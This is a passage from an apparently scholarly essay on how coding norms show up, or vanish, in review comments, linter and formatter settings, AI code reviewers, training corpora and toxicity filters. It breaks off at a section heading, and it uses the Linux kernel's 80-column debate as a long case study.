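Programmers publish drafts of their code and reviewers' comments on them every day, whereas few writers publish the drafts from which an editor removed dashes, or the editor's reasons. Before a change to a shared program takes effect, other programmers usually read it, comment on particular lines and ask for revisions, a process called code review. On GitHub, the most popular site for such work, a proposed change is called a pull request, and anyone can read the comments on pull requests in open-source projects.

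Suppose a programmer proposes a change that contains this line:

`d = end_date - start_date`

It works out how many days a job stayed open and stores the answer under the name "d". Such a named value is called a variable. A reviewer comments, "Please call this days_open. We don't use one-letter names here." The programmer replies "Done" and submits a revised version:

`days_open = end_date - start_date`

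Suppose a project uses descriptive names, and a reviewer's comment states this rule and criticises a programmer for naming something "d". The comment is a sanction, because it criticises a departure from the project's pattern and holds up approval. The programmer's correction is to change "d" to "days_open", and the reviewer then approves the line. Both versions do the same calculation, so the computer's requirements don't explain the choice. Someone who later downloads the finished program sees only "days_open" and can't tell that a reviewer prompted the change.

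### How often reviewers comment on conventions

*Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) examined 169 randomly selected code reviews at Microsoft, containing 1,093 threads, each a discussion of one part of a change. In 18 per cent of the threads, someone gave feedback about coding conventions, which are restrictions on how people write code that the programming language does not impose. Half of these threads (9 per cent of the total) contained suggestions for better names, and 2 per cent of the total concerned formatting.

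They also read 1,000 commit messages from eight open-source projects. A commit is a saved change to the code, and its message describes the change. The table gives the share of reviews and commit messages that mentioned each subject, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The interval for the 4 per cent figure is a rough calculation from the sample size.

| Subject | Reviews | Commits |
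|---|---|---|
| Any convention | 38% (31–46) | 4% (3–5) |
| Naming | 24% (17–31) | 1% (1–2) |
| Formatting | 9% (6–15) | 2% (1–3) |

Allamanis and colleagues call the commit figures lower bounds because programmers don't always mention in the commit message that they tidied a name or spacing. The review figures also miss some corrections, since programmers fix many faults before anyone else sees the code.

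The table suggests that reviews are a much richer source than commit messages, but it doesn't show how many faults reviewers catch and how many they miss, because the reviews and the commits came from different organisations. Microsoft completed just over 126,000 reviews in February 2014. If the sample was typical, between about 21,000 and 39,000 of those reviews included a request about names. But Microsoft's reviews are private, so a web corpus would contain none of these requests.

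### Conventions inferred from frequency

Allamanis and colleagues also built a tool, Naturalize, that infers a project's conventions without reading any comments. It uses a simple language model that estimates how likely each word or symbol in the code is, given the four before it. To check a name, the tool collects other names that appear in similar surroundings elsewhere in the project, substitutes each in turn and scores the result:

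s(y) = (1/N) log P(y)

Here y is a piece of code, N is the number of words and symbols in it, and P(y) is its probability according to the model. Naturalize suggests a substitute if it scores higher than the original by more than a set margin. In one review at Microsoft, a colleague objected that the names "res" and "str" were not informative enough, and the author changed them to "queryResults" and "queryStrings". Allamanis and colleagues expect that Naturalize would have flagged the short names too, because they were unusual for that team.

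Allamanis and colleagues tested the tool by hiding names in ten open-source projects and having it predict them. When it had to make suggestions for half of the names, its top suggestions were right 94 per cent of the time. Names are therefore highly predictable, but this doesn't show that anyone would object to a different one. Programmers may repeat a name because they copied the surrounding lines or because their editing software suggested it. Allamanis and colleagues distinguish "laws", which a team states and enforces, from "mores", which emerge without anyone stating them. Counting alone can't distinguish either of these from a habit that nobody cares about.

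A team may even consider a frequent form wrong. Allamanis and colleagues sent 18 of the tool's suggestions to five projects, which accepted 14 of them (12, according to one passage). One suggestion that met resistance was to rename a variable from "e" to "t" in JUnit, a program for testing Java code. The developers replied that "we should consistently use e". When Allamanis and colleagues showed them where the code had "t", the developers changed it to "e". The tool had found a real inconsistency but recommended the wrong form. The developers settled which form was the norm by saying "should", one of the words that Hart associated with rules.

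### What linters miss

Reviewers also uphold many standards that nobody has built into software. *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews* (Oliveira, Santos and colleagues, 2024) is based on a sample of 2,401 comments from 363 open-source Java projects. About 42 per cent of the comments were about how easy the code was to understand. Oliveira and colleagues studied 385 of these closely and found that programmers had made the requested change in 323. They then checked whether any of four popular linters, which check code automatically, had a rule that could have detected the problem.

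The linters could have detected 89 of the 323 problems, or 28 per cent. They covered 25 of 37 formatting problems but only 7 of 71 bad names. A linter can detect that a name starts with the wrong kind of letter, but it can't tell that "getDates" should be "getDateRange". The researchers read the descriptions of 1,315 rules and did not run the programs, so they may have missed some detectable problems. Some projects may also have been using linters already, which would have caught some problems before reviewers saw them. The 28 per cent includes only problems that reviewers noticed, so linters may cover a larger share of all the standards that programmers uphold.

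At Google, reviewers often support a comment with a link to the company's written advice. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, a language model that Google trained on such comments, among other data. It learned to point to a line of code and name the page of advice that the line goes against. Three of the researchers examined the 50 pages it cited most often and judged that 33 were beyond the scope of traditional automatic checks. They initially disagreed about 15 per cent of the pages, so 33 is approximate. The sample also reflects the practices the model cited most, which may not be those that people cite most.

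Both studies suggest that someone who learned a project's norms only from its linter would miss much of what reviewers ask for, especially about names and explanations.

### Rules extracted from comments

*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by GA technologies, a Japanese property technology company, to turn old review comments into rules for an AI reviewer called Kleene. The work started with 3,579 comment threads, most of which language models discarded as too specific, of little value or duplicates. For each remaining thread, a model reviewed the original code up to three times without seeing the human comment. The thread could become a rule only if the model missed the issue in all its attempts, which happened in 627 of 974 recorded tests. The company eventually put 544 rules into use, covering correctness and design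 as well as style.

Over 65 days of use, 464 rules had at least one opportunity to be relevant, meaning that Kleene's rule-based reviewer ran on the project to which the rule belonged. The numbers then fell at each stage:

| Stage | Rules | Share of 464 |
|---|---|---|
| Kleene named the rule in a draft comment | 259 | 56% |
| Kleene kept at least one such comment to show | 195 | 42% |
| The records show a code change after one | 94 | 20% |

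These figures don't show how many rules the programmers accepted. In one mode, Kleene repairs the code itself, and the records count this as a change even though no programmer made a decision. The figures also don't show why the other rules had no effect. Kleene never named 205 of them, but it doesn't record which rules it consulted. A rule may have gone unnamed because the situation never arose, because Kleene failed to find the rule, or because it found the rule and correctly made no comment. Even if its comments had been spread over the rules at random, about 130 would have gone unnamed. An unused rule is therefore poor evidence that the original reviewer's standard was unimportant.

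The extracted rules also contain much that no reviewer wrote. Asada and colleagues traced 12 rules back to their sources and looked at the 56 clauses that Kleene had later given as reasons. Only 2 clauses appeared explicitly in a reviewer's comment. Another 38 added conditions or steps to something a reviewer had said, and the researchers could find no source for the other 16. Anyone who treated the rules as a record of the company's norms would credit its reviewers with many conditions that a language model had added.

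The original comments were useful even without this elaboration. In one, a reviewer asked a colleague not to abbreviate "opportunity". When Asada and colleagues gave a language model this single sentence along with new code, the model flagged two other abbreviated names, one of them "bk". It flagged neither without the sentence. The model found the fault in 3 of ten faulty test cases with no guidance, 8 with the original comments and all 10 with the extracted rules.

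But the model also applied the comments too broadly. In five cases covered by an exception to the rule, it required a forbidden change four times when it had only the comments and twice when it had the rule, which stated the exception. Five cases are too few to establish a difference between comments and rules, but the result fits how reviewers write, since a reviewer who asks for one abbreviation to be spelled out has no reason to list the ones that are fine.

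### One reviewer's taste

A review comment proves that one person or program preferred something else, but not that the project has a norm. Oliveira and colleagues describe a reviewer who asked for an "if" statement to be replaced with a more compact expression to make the code easier to read. In another project, a reviewer asked for the opposite change, also to improve understanding. The two projects may have different norms, or the reviewers may just have different tastes. The comments alone don't establish which, and only 50 of the 385 stated explicitly that the aim was to make the code easier to understand.

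Reviewers often mark small requests with the word "nit", short for "nitpick", as in "nit: this. is redundant here". The label usually means that approval doesn't depend on the change. It lowers the intensity of the norm on Jackson's curve, but it isn't evidence against the norm, since a reviewer who writes "Nit: Typo" still thinks the spelling is wrong.

Of the 62 suggestions that Oliveira and colleagues counted as not accepted, 25 led the code's author to argue for the original version. In one case, a reviewer wanted a variable to start with the value "false", and the author replied that this was redundant because Java would set it to "false" anyway. Authors who defend their code may be following a different norm, unlike those who answer "Sorry, I forgot" and so accept the criticism as justified.

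If the author makes the change, the comment becomes only somewhat stronger evidence of a norm. Authors made 84 per cent of the changes requested for the sake of understanding, and 66 per cent of those requested in a comparison sample of other comments. A reviewer can delay approval, so renaming a variable is often easier than arguing about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that authors comply with 90 per cent of requests that express a shared norm and 75 per cent of those that express only the reviewer's taste. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2 for compliance and 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4 for a refusal, so a refusal moves the odds further.

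A link to a written rule is better evidence, because it shows that the standard is not just the reviewer's own and that somebody still applies it. But the rule may have changed since the comment was written. Soon after Google released AutoCommenter to about 3,000 volunteers, many of them complained about its comments on how to import code in Python. Google had changed its advice early in 2022, but the model had also learned from older comments, which had correctly cited the version in force at the time.

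As with the edits against "comprised of", repeated comments are the most useful sign of a norm if they come from different people, especially reviewers who work on different parts of the program. A low number of comments is harder to interpret. Vijayvergiya and colleagues note that reviewers may mention a fault once and expect the author to correct it everywhere, and that they may not know every rule or may be concentrating on something else. A line with no comments may therefore still break a norm.

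### Comments written by software

Some review comments come from bots, though they can read as if a person wrote them. For example, a bot called codeclimate reported that a piece of code had 59 lines when the limit was 30, and suggested rewriting it. Oliveira and colleagues discarded such comments because no human reviewer had judged the code. Like AutoModerator's removals on Reddit, a thousand such comments may reflect a single decision, perhaps only to accept the program's default limit.

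Comments from AI reviewers are harder to assess, because a model can generalise from people's comments without learning which violations people tolerate. Google's AutoCommenter flagged explanatory notes in the code that lacked a final full stop. A rule does require the full stop, but Google's human reviewers often let the omission pass. Google eventually stopped the model from citing 22 pages of advice that led to unhelpful comments like this one. Counting the model's comments before then would have overstated how much Google's programmers cared about full stops.

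Asada and colleagues found a different problem in Kleene's comments. They read 79 comments that named one of the 12 rules they had traced, not counting those they had used to select the rules. Kleene requested no change in 45 of the 79, and in 27 of those 45 it said that the rule did apply. Sometimes it postponed the change, and sometimes it considered the rule's purpose already met. A search for rule names would count all 79 comments as sanctions, although only 34 requested a change.

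How programmers respond to an AI comment gives some indication of whether they share the standard. Google's researchers estimated that programmers resolved about 40 per cent of AutoCommenter's comments. They compared 6,000 pairs of code versions and found that the problem had apparently gone in half. They checked 40 of those cases by hand, and in 80 per cent the programmer had actually fixed it. The 40 per cent rate isn't directly comparable with the 84 per cent for human reviewers, because the projects, kinds of comment and methods differed.

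### Review comments in code corpora

A language model can learn from review comments only if its training data includes them. The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, includes them. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), its source files come from the latest version of each project's main branch, which leaves out earlier drafts and reviewers' comments. The paper also describes a separate collection of pull requests, with their descriptions, discussions and review comments. The researchers started with about 300 million pull requests and used about 3.3 million to train their models.

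This collection preserves sanctions better than the current text of Wikipedia does. Each review comment normally comes with the code it refers to, unless that code is longer than 10,000 characters. A reader could therefore find both the original "d" and the request to change it. The researchers removed most comments shorter than 20 characters but kept short review comments, so "wrong indent?" would remain.

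They also removed pull requests that bots had opened or that only bots had commented on, and deleted bots' comments from the rest. For the related collection of GitHub issues, where people report faults and request features, they identified bots by keywords in their usernames. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes an earlier model, reports that removing bots' comments cut 17 per cent of events from its issues and pull requests. When the later project applied the filter to issues alone, the filter removed only 3 per cent, apparently because bots are much more active in pull requests.

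A newer collection shows how much such filters discard. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 16.4 million pull requests. They suspected bot activity in 25 per cent, and 24.5 per cent, including some of the same pull requests, were unmerged or unapproved. After these and other filters, 18.6 per cent remained. The final training set has about two comments per pull request. It records the code only before and after the whole pull request, so a name that the author replaced during review may appear only in the comment about it.

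Both collections leave out changes that the project never accepted. This makes sense for teaching a model to write good code, but refusing a change is the strongest sanction a reviewer has. Some of the discarded pull requests were abandoned, and others probably contain the longest arguments about what the project will tolerate.

The Stack v2 also limits how many pull requests come from any one project. If a project still has more than 1,000 after filtering, the collection keeps only 100 of them. Suppose a project has 5,000 and reviewers mention a naming rule in ten. Each pull request has a 2 per cent chance of selection, so the chance that at least one of the ten survives is:

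1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

A norm shared by many projects would still appear often, but one specific to this project would probably disappear. The collection also anonymises usernames, and in issues it replaces them with numbers that identify participants only within one conversation. If it treats pull requests the same way, nobody can check whether ten requests for longer names came from ten reviewers or from one.

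Filters for bots may also miss AI reviewers. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests reviewed by AI agents, relies on GitHub's label for each account, "User" or "Bot". If a person pasted a chatbot's criticism into a comment, it would count as a human's. In Google's review system, AutoCommenter's comments differ in appearance from a person's mainly in background colour, which plain text doesn't preserve.

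Programmers run Kleene on their own computers before requesting a review, so its comments never appear in pull requests. If programmers widely adopt tools like it, public reviews will contain fewer requests to spell out abbreviations, even if reviewers dislike abbreviations as much as before.

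## Linter rules and automatic formatters

Linters and formatters usually run before a reviewer sees the code. A linter only reports violations, whereas a formatter changes the layout itself, which leaves nothing to report. The finished code is highly regular and doesn't show what the tools changed. But projects usually keep the tools' settings in files beside the code, and these often show which patterns somebody chose.

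### How the tools work

A linter splits code into words and symbols, works out how they fit together and checks the result against a list of rules. Checkstyle, the most commonly used linter for Java, lets each project choose its own rules. *Styler* (Loriot, Madeiral and Monperrus, 2019) reproduces a message that Checkstyle produced for line 812 of a program: "'{' at column 82 should be on a new line". The rule behind the message, LeftCurly, governs where the opening brace of a block of code goes. Java runs the same way wherever the brace is, so the rule is purely a convention. Checkstyle's default puts the brace at the end of the line, so somebody must have changed the setting or copied it from someone who had.

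A formatter analyses code in much the same way, but it discards most of the author's layout and prints the code again according to its own rules. Suppose a Python programmer writes:

```
def days_open(start,end,unit = 'days'):
    total=end-start
    return describe( total,unit )
```

Black, a popular formatter for Python, turns this into:

```
def days_open(start, end, unit="days"):
    total = end - start
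    return describe(total, unit)
```

Black has changed the spaces and quotation marks, but the program still does the same calculation. Black doesn't change names, so it would have left a variable called "d" alone.

### A failed build as a sanction

Many projects have a server that builds and tests the program whenever someone proposes a change, a practice called continuous integration. If the build includes a linter and treats violations as errors, one misplaced brace makes the build fail. The project normally won't accept the change until its author moves the brace. This is a sanction, even if nobody disapproves at the time. The disapproval came from whoever decided that the rule should stop the build instead of producing a warning.

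Programs enforce a limit much more exactly than people do. *Line length*, a page from an Imperial College London programming course, recommends Python's limit of 79 characters, but the lecturer has no time to count the characters in every line, so students can expect a reprimand only if a line is obviously too long, perhaps at 100. A linter set to 79 reports a line of 80 characters just as it reports one of 200. Jackson's curve would therefore drop abruptly at 80 if it were drawn from the linter's reports, whereas the lecturer's approval declines gradually.

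Programmers can also follow a rule they don't accept because breaking it would make a build fail. On Python's issue tracker, Guido van Rossum (2013), who created the language, wrote that he hated pep8, a linter named after the official style guide. He thought it covered only a small part of the guide and led people to "contort their code to shut up the tool" when they should have used common sense. Another participant had pointed out that some packages ran pep8 as part of their tests, so a change to the guide could make those tests fail. Coghlan (2013), who co-wrote the guide, worried that checking line length automatically in Python's own library would stop people from using their judgement about whether an old violation was worth fixing.

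Programmers who obey a rule only so that the build passes resemble Holmes's "bad man". Their code looks the same as that of programmers who accept the rule.

### Where 80 columns came from

Programmers usually attribute the old limit of 80 characters per line to the width of terminals, the screens and keyboards through which people once used a shared computer. *IBM, sonic delay lines, and the history of the 80×24 display* (Shirriff, 2019) traces that width further back, to the punch card that IBM introduced in 1928, which held 80 characters. IBM designed its 2260 terminal of 1965 partly to replace cards for entering data, so the largest model showed 80 characters on a line. The 3270, released in 1971, had 80 columns and 24 lines, and it sold so well that competitors matched it.

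Shirriff rejects the theory that technology made this size inevitable. In the mid-1970s, manufacturers sold terminals with dozens of screen sizes, from 32 columns by 8 lines to 133 by 64. Most of these sizes disappeared as the technology improved, the opposite of what we would expect if technology had forced engineers to use 80 columns. The width was a by-product of compatibility with cards and then with IBM. For a programmer given an 80-column terminal, however, it was the most the screen could show.

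Python's style guide, van Rossum, Warsaw and Coghlan's *PEP 8* (2001), limits lines to 79 characters. Barry Warsaw explained on Python's issue tracker in 2013 why the limit is not 80. Some text editors, such as Emacs, put a marker in the last column of an 80-column window when a line wraps, which leaves room for only 79 characters.

Until 2013, Python's style guide, PEP 8, limited lines to 79 characters because many devices could still show only 80 and because narrow windows fit side by side on a screen. A draft revision in July 2013 deleted the first reason but kept the second and the limit itself. Reedy (2013), in *PEP8 79 char max*, expected the limit to rise to 100, since 80-character devices were now rare. The draft briefly allowed up to 99 characters where this made code easier to read. Then van Rossum (2013) restored 79 as the general rule. Teams may agree to go up to 99, but Python's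 own library must stay at 79. He also regretted, with a sad face, that many contributors to the library ignored the limit.

Some people defended the line-length limit for reasons unrelated to terminals. D'Aprano (2013), in *PEP 8 modernisation*, passed on the argument that printers have long settled on 70 to 80 characters per line because such lines are easy to read. A contributor to *Maximum line length restriction*, a discussion on Python's forum, also cited print, but gave the usual length as 55 to 65 characters and attributed it to "the biology of vision". The blog post *80 characters?* (2025) lists five benefits of the limit, none of which concerns old terminals; one is a common standard for the community.

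These arguments may be sound, but nobody starting from them would have arrived at 79. The number comes from the 80 columns of a punch card, less one for an editor's marker. The reasons people give for a rule are good evidence that they uphold it now, but poor evidence of how it began. A reader who had only the present guide would correctly conclude that the limit is a norm, but would probably think somebody chose 79 to fit windows side by side.

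### The Linux kernel relaxes its check

The developers of the Linux kernel have kept 80 columns as their limit on line length but have repeatedly weakened the rule. In 2004 one of them called the limit silly because hardly anyone still worked on an 80-column screen. Andrew Morton (2004), a senior developer, replied that any other number would attract the same objection, and that without a fixed limit everybody would need a window as wide as the widest in use. He defended having a shared limit even though he said that 80 columns "sucks" and that he would have preferred 96.

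By 2007 the kernel's style guide described 80 columns as "a hard limit". In a message that Juhl (2007) quotes, Alan Cox, another senior developer, called this a bug in the documentation. Two months later, Cox (2007) changed the wording in *CodingStyle* to "a strongly preferred limit" because, he said, the old text was "wishful thinking and misleading" and did not reflect how people wrote the kernel. He compared it to prescriptive grammar. Anyone who had taken the earlier rule literally would have overestimated how strictly developers followed it.

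The kernel also has a script, checkpatch, that examines proposed changes and used to warn about lines longer than 80 characters. Linux Journal's *Line Length Limits in the Kernel* quotes an earlier message in which Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, wanted to keep 80 columns and blamed "that damn patch-check script". According to the magazine, he wanted people with ancient hardware to take part on equal terms.

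In May 2020 Torvalds argued the other way on the kernel mailing list. He wrote that breaking a line makes code harder to search because basic tools such as grep work line by line (Torvalds 2020). His own main window was 142 characters wide. He noted that some terminals had 132 columns even in the 1980s, and that the 80 columns of a modern terminal window were "just an initial default" that anyone could change. He now thought people with restrictive hardware should not make things less convenient for everyone else.

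About four hours later, Joe Perches submitted a change that Torvalds accepted. *checkpatch/coding-style* (Perches, 2020) raised the script's threshold from 80 to 100 and removed "strongly" from the written rule, which still preferred 80. Perches explained that 100 was not a hard limit either, but a length at which one might reasonably ask what the author was doing. When the developer Andreas Dilger asked what the benefit was, given that most files kept to 80, Perches answered that he didn't much care either way, so the person who writes a rule down may have no strong opinion about it.

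Since then the guide and the script have contained different numbers, and some developers have taken the script's number to be the rule. In August 2020 Dewar (2020), in *[PATCH] clang-format*, proposed changing the settings of a formatter because the kernel's style now allowed 100 columns. Five years later a developer with the user name ptesarik, citing a reviewer's comment that a line was "still under the 100 character limit", asked colleagues where this limit came from, since the guide still gave 80 as the preferred limit. One colleague answered that it came from checkpatch, that people sometimes identify the script with the coding style, and that a few maintainers had come to prefer 100. Some reviewers thus came to hold others to a threshold that its author had said was not a hard limit.

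A script also can't apply the written rule as it stands. The guide allows a longer line if this makes the code much more readable and hides no information, and judging that takes a person. Perches (2021) gives the example of "a = b + c;" with long names in place of the letters. If each name has 25 characters, the line comes to 82:

3 × 25 + 7 = 82

He would let such a simple line stand, but said that checkpatch and formatters lack "taste". Adams likewise said that the traffic signal is cruder than the reasons behind it.

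The 80-column rule still has defenders, although old hardware no longer justifies it and most of its automatic enforcement is gone. During the 2020 dispute, Schaufler (2020) conceded that any limit was arbitrary and that nobody used the old terminals any more, but he wanted "80 forever" because a narrow window requires less movement of the neck and mouse. When Steven Rostedt proposed raising the preferred length to 100 in 2022, Randy Dunlap and Perches (2022) objected that readers have trouble finding the next line after a long one. In April 2026, *Linux kernel coding style*, part of the kernel documentation, still gave 80 columns as the preferred limit.

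Little of this would be visible in the code. As Torvalds (2009) said in an earlier argument, very few lines come anywhere near 80 characters, so a high share of shorter lines proves almost nothing. Comparing the number of lines of 78 to 80 characters with the number of 81 to 83 would be more informative. A sudden drop would suggest that something had made people break lines at 80, but it would look much the same whether the cause was a conviction, a warning from a script or a formatter's default.

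### Uniform code from a formatter

Gofmt, the formatter that comes with the programming language Go, indents with tabs and has no settings for changing the layout, so nearly all published Go code looks alike. Go programmers have a saying that gofmt's style is nobody's favourite but gofmt is everybody's. They value avoiding arguments about layout more than any particular layout, much as Morton valued a shared limit more than the number 80.

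Black offers only a few settings. Its default line length is 88, which matches neither the limit in PEP 8 nor the 80 columns of a standard punch card. Black also changes single quotation marks around text to double ones wherever it can. PEP 8 recommends neither style, only that each project pick a rule and stick to it.

Imagine three Python projects whose code has double quotation marks throughout and no line over 88 characters. In one, the team discussed quotation marks and chose double ones. In another, somebody installed Black years ago and nobody has thought about layout since. In the last, people insist that everyone run Black and would accept whatever it produced. A reader of the code couldn't tell these projects apart, but they have different norms:

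- The team that chose double quotation marks would regard a single one as a mistake even without Black.
- Where nobody has thought about layout, double quotation marks are an artefact of Black, and a contributor who used single ones would offend no one.
- Where people insist on Black, the mistake is to submit code without running it. The quotation marks are incidental.

If Black's developers switched to single quotation marks in the next version, a team that had chosen double ones would look for a setting to keep them, while people who insist on Black would accept the change and reformat their code.

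### Which files to consult

The files around the code often distinguish these cases. The table lists the most useful places to look.

| Place | What suggests a real choice | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | A value that differs from the tool's default | Somebody may have copied the whole file from another project |
| Contribution guide | A reason for the layout, as opposed to a bare instruction to run the formatter | The guide may be out of date |
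| Build settings | A violation stops the change and doesn't just produce a warning | A template may have supplied the setting |
| Disabled rules | Somebody met the rule and rejected it | People may have switched it off only to get old code through |
| Inline exemptions | The author accepts the rule but claims an exception for one line | Frequent exemptions suggest that people don't accept the rule |

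In Python, a programmer can exempt a line from a linter rule by adding the comment "# noqa". The guide *python style guide* advises reserving this for special cases. The comment is a little like an apology, since it would be unnecessary if the rule didn't apply. It is also one of the few pieces of evidence of the rule that stay in the finished code, beside the violation.

Disabled rules require more care. The same guide describes a Python linter that by default skips several checks on which programmers disagree. If a user gives the linter a list of checks to ignore, that list replaces the default one, and the checks that were off come back on. Two of them contradict each other. W503 reports a line break before an operator such as "+", and W504 reports a line break after one. A team that disabled a single unrelated rule could therefore have both in force without anyone having wanted either.

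Many projects have no such file, or none that is easy to find. Loriot and colleagues searched 148,127 Java projects on GitHub for Checkstyle rules in June 2020 and found them in 3,793, or 2.6 per cent. They looked only for common file names, so the true share is higher, and other projects may use a different tool or rely on reviewers. A missing file is almost no evidence that a project lacks norms about layout. Some file names, such as "google_checks.xml", suggest that a project adopted another organisation's rules as a package. Adopting a package shows that somebody wanted a standard, though they may not have cared about every rule in it.

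### From a written standard to a linter's settings

Even a deliberate setting may not match the standard it is meant to enforce. In *Still Manual?*, Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the conversion of written standards into linter settings with LintCFG, a system based on a language model. LintCFG first translates each sentence of a standard into a small formal language. For example, a sentence in Google's Java guide requires certain tags in explanatory comments to follow a fixed order and never to have an empty description, and LintCFG turns it into two mandatory rules. It then finds the linter settings for each rule, chooses their values, checks that they agree with the rule and writes the configuration file.

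The translation into the formal language scored over 90 per cent on both precision (the share of its output that was correct) and recall (the share of the correct output that it produced). The Checkstyle settings scored only around 70 per cent on both, but their precision was still more than twice that of the best alternative that Zhang and colleagues tested.

People also have trouble configuring linters to match a coding standard. Zhang and colleagues looked at 500 Stack Overflow questions about linters and standards and found 90 about this problem. In 40, the user didn't know whether the linter could check the rule at all. In the other 50, the user couldn't find the right option or had set it wrongly. One user had misunderstood the "exception" option and needed "markers" instead. The questions came from a targeted search, so they don't show how common such trouble is. But they do show that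 an unusual setting may be a mistake, and that a rule may be missing from the configuration because the linter can't check it.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Many projects now also keep a file, typically named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with instructions for coding agents, which are programs that use language models to edit code and run commands. Such a file might contain "Run gofmt before every commit" or "Use full words in variable names". These are rule statements, and they can be unusually explicit because an agent new to a project hasn't spent months learning the team's habits. A team may therefore write down a standard that it had previously conveyed only in reviews.

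However, an agent can also draft the file by describing patterns in the existing code. It might write "Use double quotation marks" for a project that has them only because of Black. If nobody objects and later agents follow the instruction, the project has a written rule for a default that no one considered. This would be codification in Liapis and Panagopoulos's sense, without correction or expectation. The file's history helps show whether anyone cares about a rule. A line that a person added just after an agent had done the opposite is close to a correction, whereas a line from the first automatic draft is weak evidence.

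Instruction files are also likely to leave out much of what a formatter handles, since "Run gofmt" covers every rule about spacing at once.

### When nobody can break the rule

The better a tool enforces a norm, the less people write about it. Let V be the number of times that people write code against the norm, a the share of these cases that a formatter repairs before anyone else sees them, and c the chance that a remaining case draws a written comment. If the cases are independent, the formula for newspaper corrections also gives the chance of at least one comment here:

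1 − (1 − c)ⁿ, where n = V(1 − a)

As an invented example, suppose V is 1,000 and c is 1 per cent. Without a formatter, a comment is almost certain, so finding none would be very strong evidence against a norm. If the formatter repairs 99 per cent of the cases, n is 10 and the chance of a comment falls to about 10 per cent. With the earlier false-alarm rate of 2 per cent for artefacts, the likelihood ratio for finding no comment is 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.92. That would lower the probability of a norm only from 50 to 48 per cent. If the formatter repairs every case, finding no comment provides no evidence about the norm.

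Automatic formatting could easily mislead someone who compares different kinds of review comment. Reviewers write a great deal about names, which formatters leave alone, and may write nothing about spacing. The lack of comments about spacing does not show that programmers are indifferent to it, since they may have cared enough to automate it.

Loriot and colleagues expected a similar shortage of violations when they built Styler, a program that learns to repair formatting errors. Because a project's history might not contain errors under every rule, they made their own. They took files without errors, inserted or deleted a space, tab or line break, and used Checkstyle to see which changes broke a rule. Styler then learned from the faulty versions, paired with the originals as corrections. It repaired 38 per cent of 11,220 real errors from 70 projects. It fixed errors under 24 rules, compared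 with 20 for Naturalize, the tool that infers conventions from frequency.

A researcher who has the project's tools as well as its code can use the same method to recover a rule that nobody mentions any more, by changing the layout and running the linter. But this shows only what the settings forbid, not whether anybody would mind if the settings changed.

To learn which formatting rules people would defend, one would have to weaken the enforcement and see who objects. The Linux kernel's developers did this in 2020, though not as a test. Checkpatch had only warned about long lines, so the norm was never fully automatic, but after Perches raised the threshold, several people wrote to defend 80 columns. If a project that uses gofmt or Black has never switched it off, even its members may not know which parts of the layout they would defend.

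## Toxicity filters and text that quotes an offence

Unlike a formatter, which repairs a fault before anyone can object to it, a toxicity filter runs after people have given offence and others have objected, so it can remove the objections along with the offences. Builders of web corpora use these filters so that their language models will produce fewer insults, threats and obscenities. Moderators often delete the worst comments before a crawler collects them, but plenty of abuse remains.

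### Word lists and classifiers

The simplest toxicity filter is a list of forbidden words. The best-known example comes from C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which researchers at Google made from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They dropped every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", whatever the rest of the page was about.

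Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, sorted a random sample of 100,000 dropped pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Because the pages were grouped by topic and not by tone, the other 69 per cent may still have included a good deal of abuse. The list was also more likely to exclude pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample the researchers read, 22 per cent of the dropped pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

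The other common filter is a classifier, which learns from labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be toxic. Perspective, a widely used one from Google's sister company Jigsaw, learned from forum comments that annotators had marked for obscenity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the corpus builder drops everything above a chosen threshold. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) kept 85 per cent of C4 with a threshold of 0.2 but only 22 per cent with 0.05. They also point out that the score estimates how likely a text is to be toxic rather than how severe it is, so 0.7 doesn't mean a worse insult than 0.5.

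Unlike a word list, a classifier can in principle take the surrounding words into account, but it may also react to superficial features. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tried an existing classifier on historical books and newspapers. The classifier tended to give higher toxicity scores to texts with many capital letters and seemed too sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army".

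### A rebuke that quotes a slur

A member of a cycling forum might use a slur for disabled people, and a moderator might reply by quoting the slur, telling members not to use it and giving "disabled" as the word to use instead. Like a good newspaper correction, this reply contains both forms and makes clear which one is wrong.

If the slur is on the list, a filter like C4's drops the page. It keeps the hundreds of other pages where members write "disabled" and nobody comments. The corpus still has many examples of the polite word, but it has lost the best evidence that members treat that word as a standard.

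A moderator's comment that says "Please don't use that word here" gets past the list if nobody else on the page has repeated the slur. But readers learn only that some word is forbidden, much as they would from a bare "[removed]" on Reddit.

The filter removes the slur itself from the corpus. A reader who guessed that people avoid the word because they think it offensive would be right about the norm but would overestimate how well people obey it. For other words, the same guess would be entirely wrong. Arnett and colleagues note that in one collection of historical newspapers "bitch", a typical entry on filter word lists, always referred to a female dog or other animal. Someone who studied dog breeders' writing in a corpus without the word might conclude that breeders avoid it out of politeness, when in fact the filter removed it.

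Toxicity filters are less likely to remove evidence of norms about spacing, relative clauses or variable names, because a complaint about double spaces, for example, doesn't have to quote anything rude. Annoyed people may still swear, though, and a blocklist that included "sucks" would drop Andrew Morton's message defending an 80-column limit.

### Counterspeech mistaken for the offence

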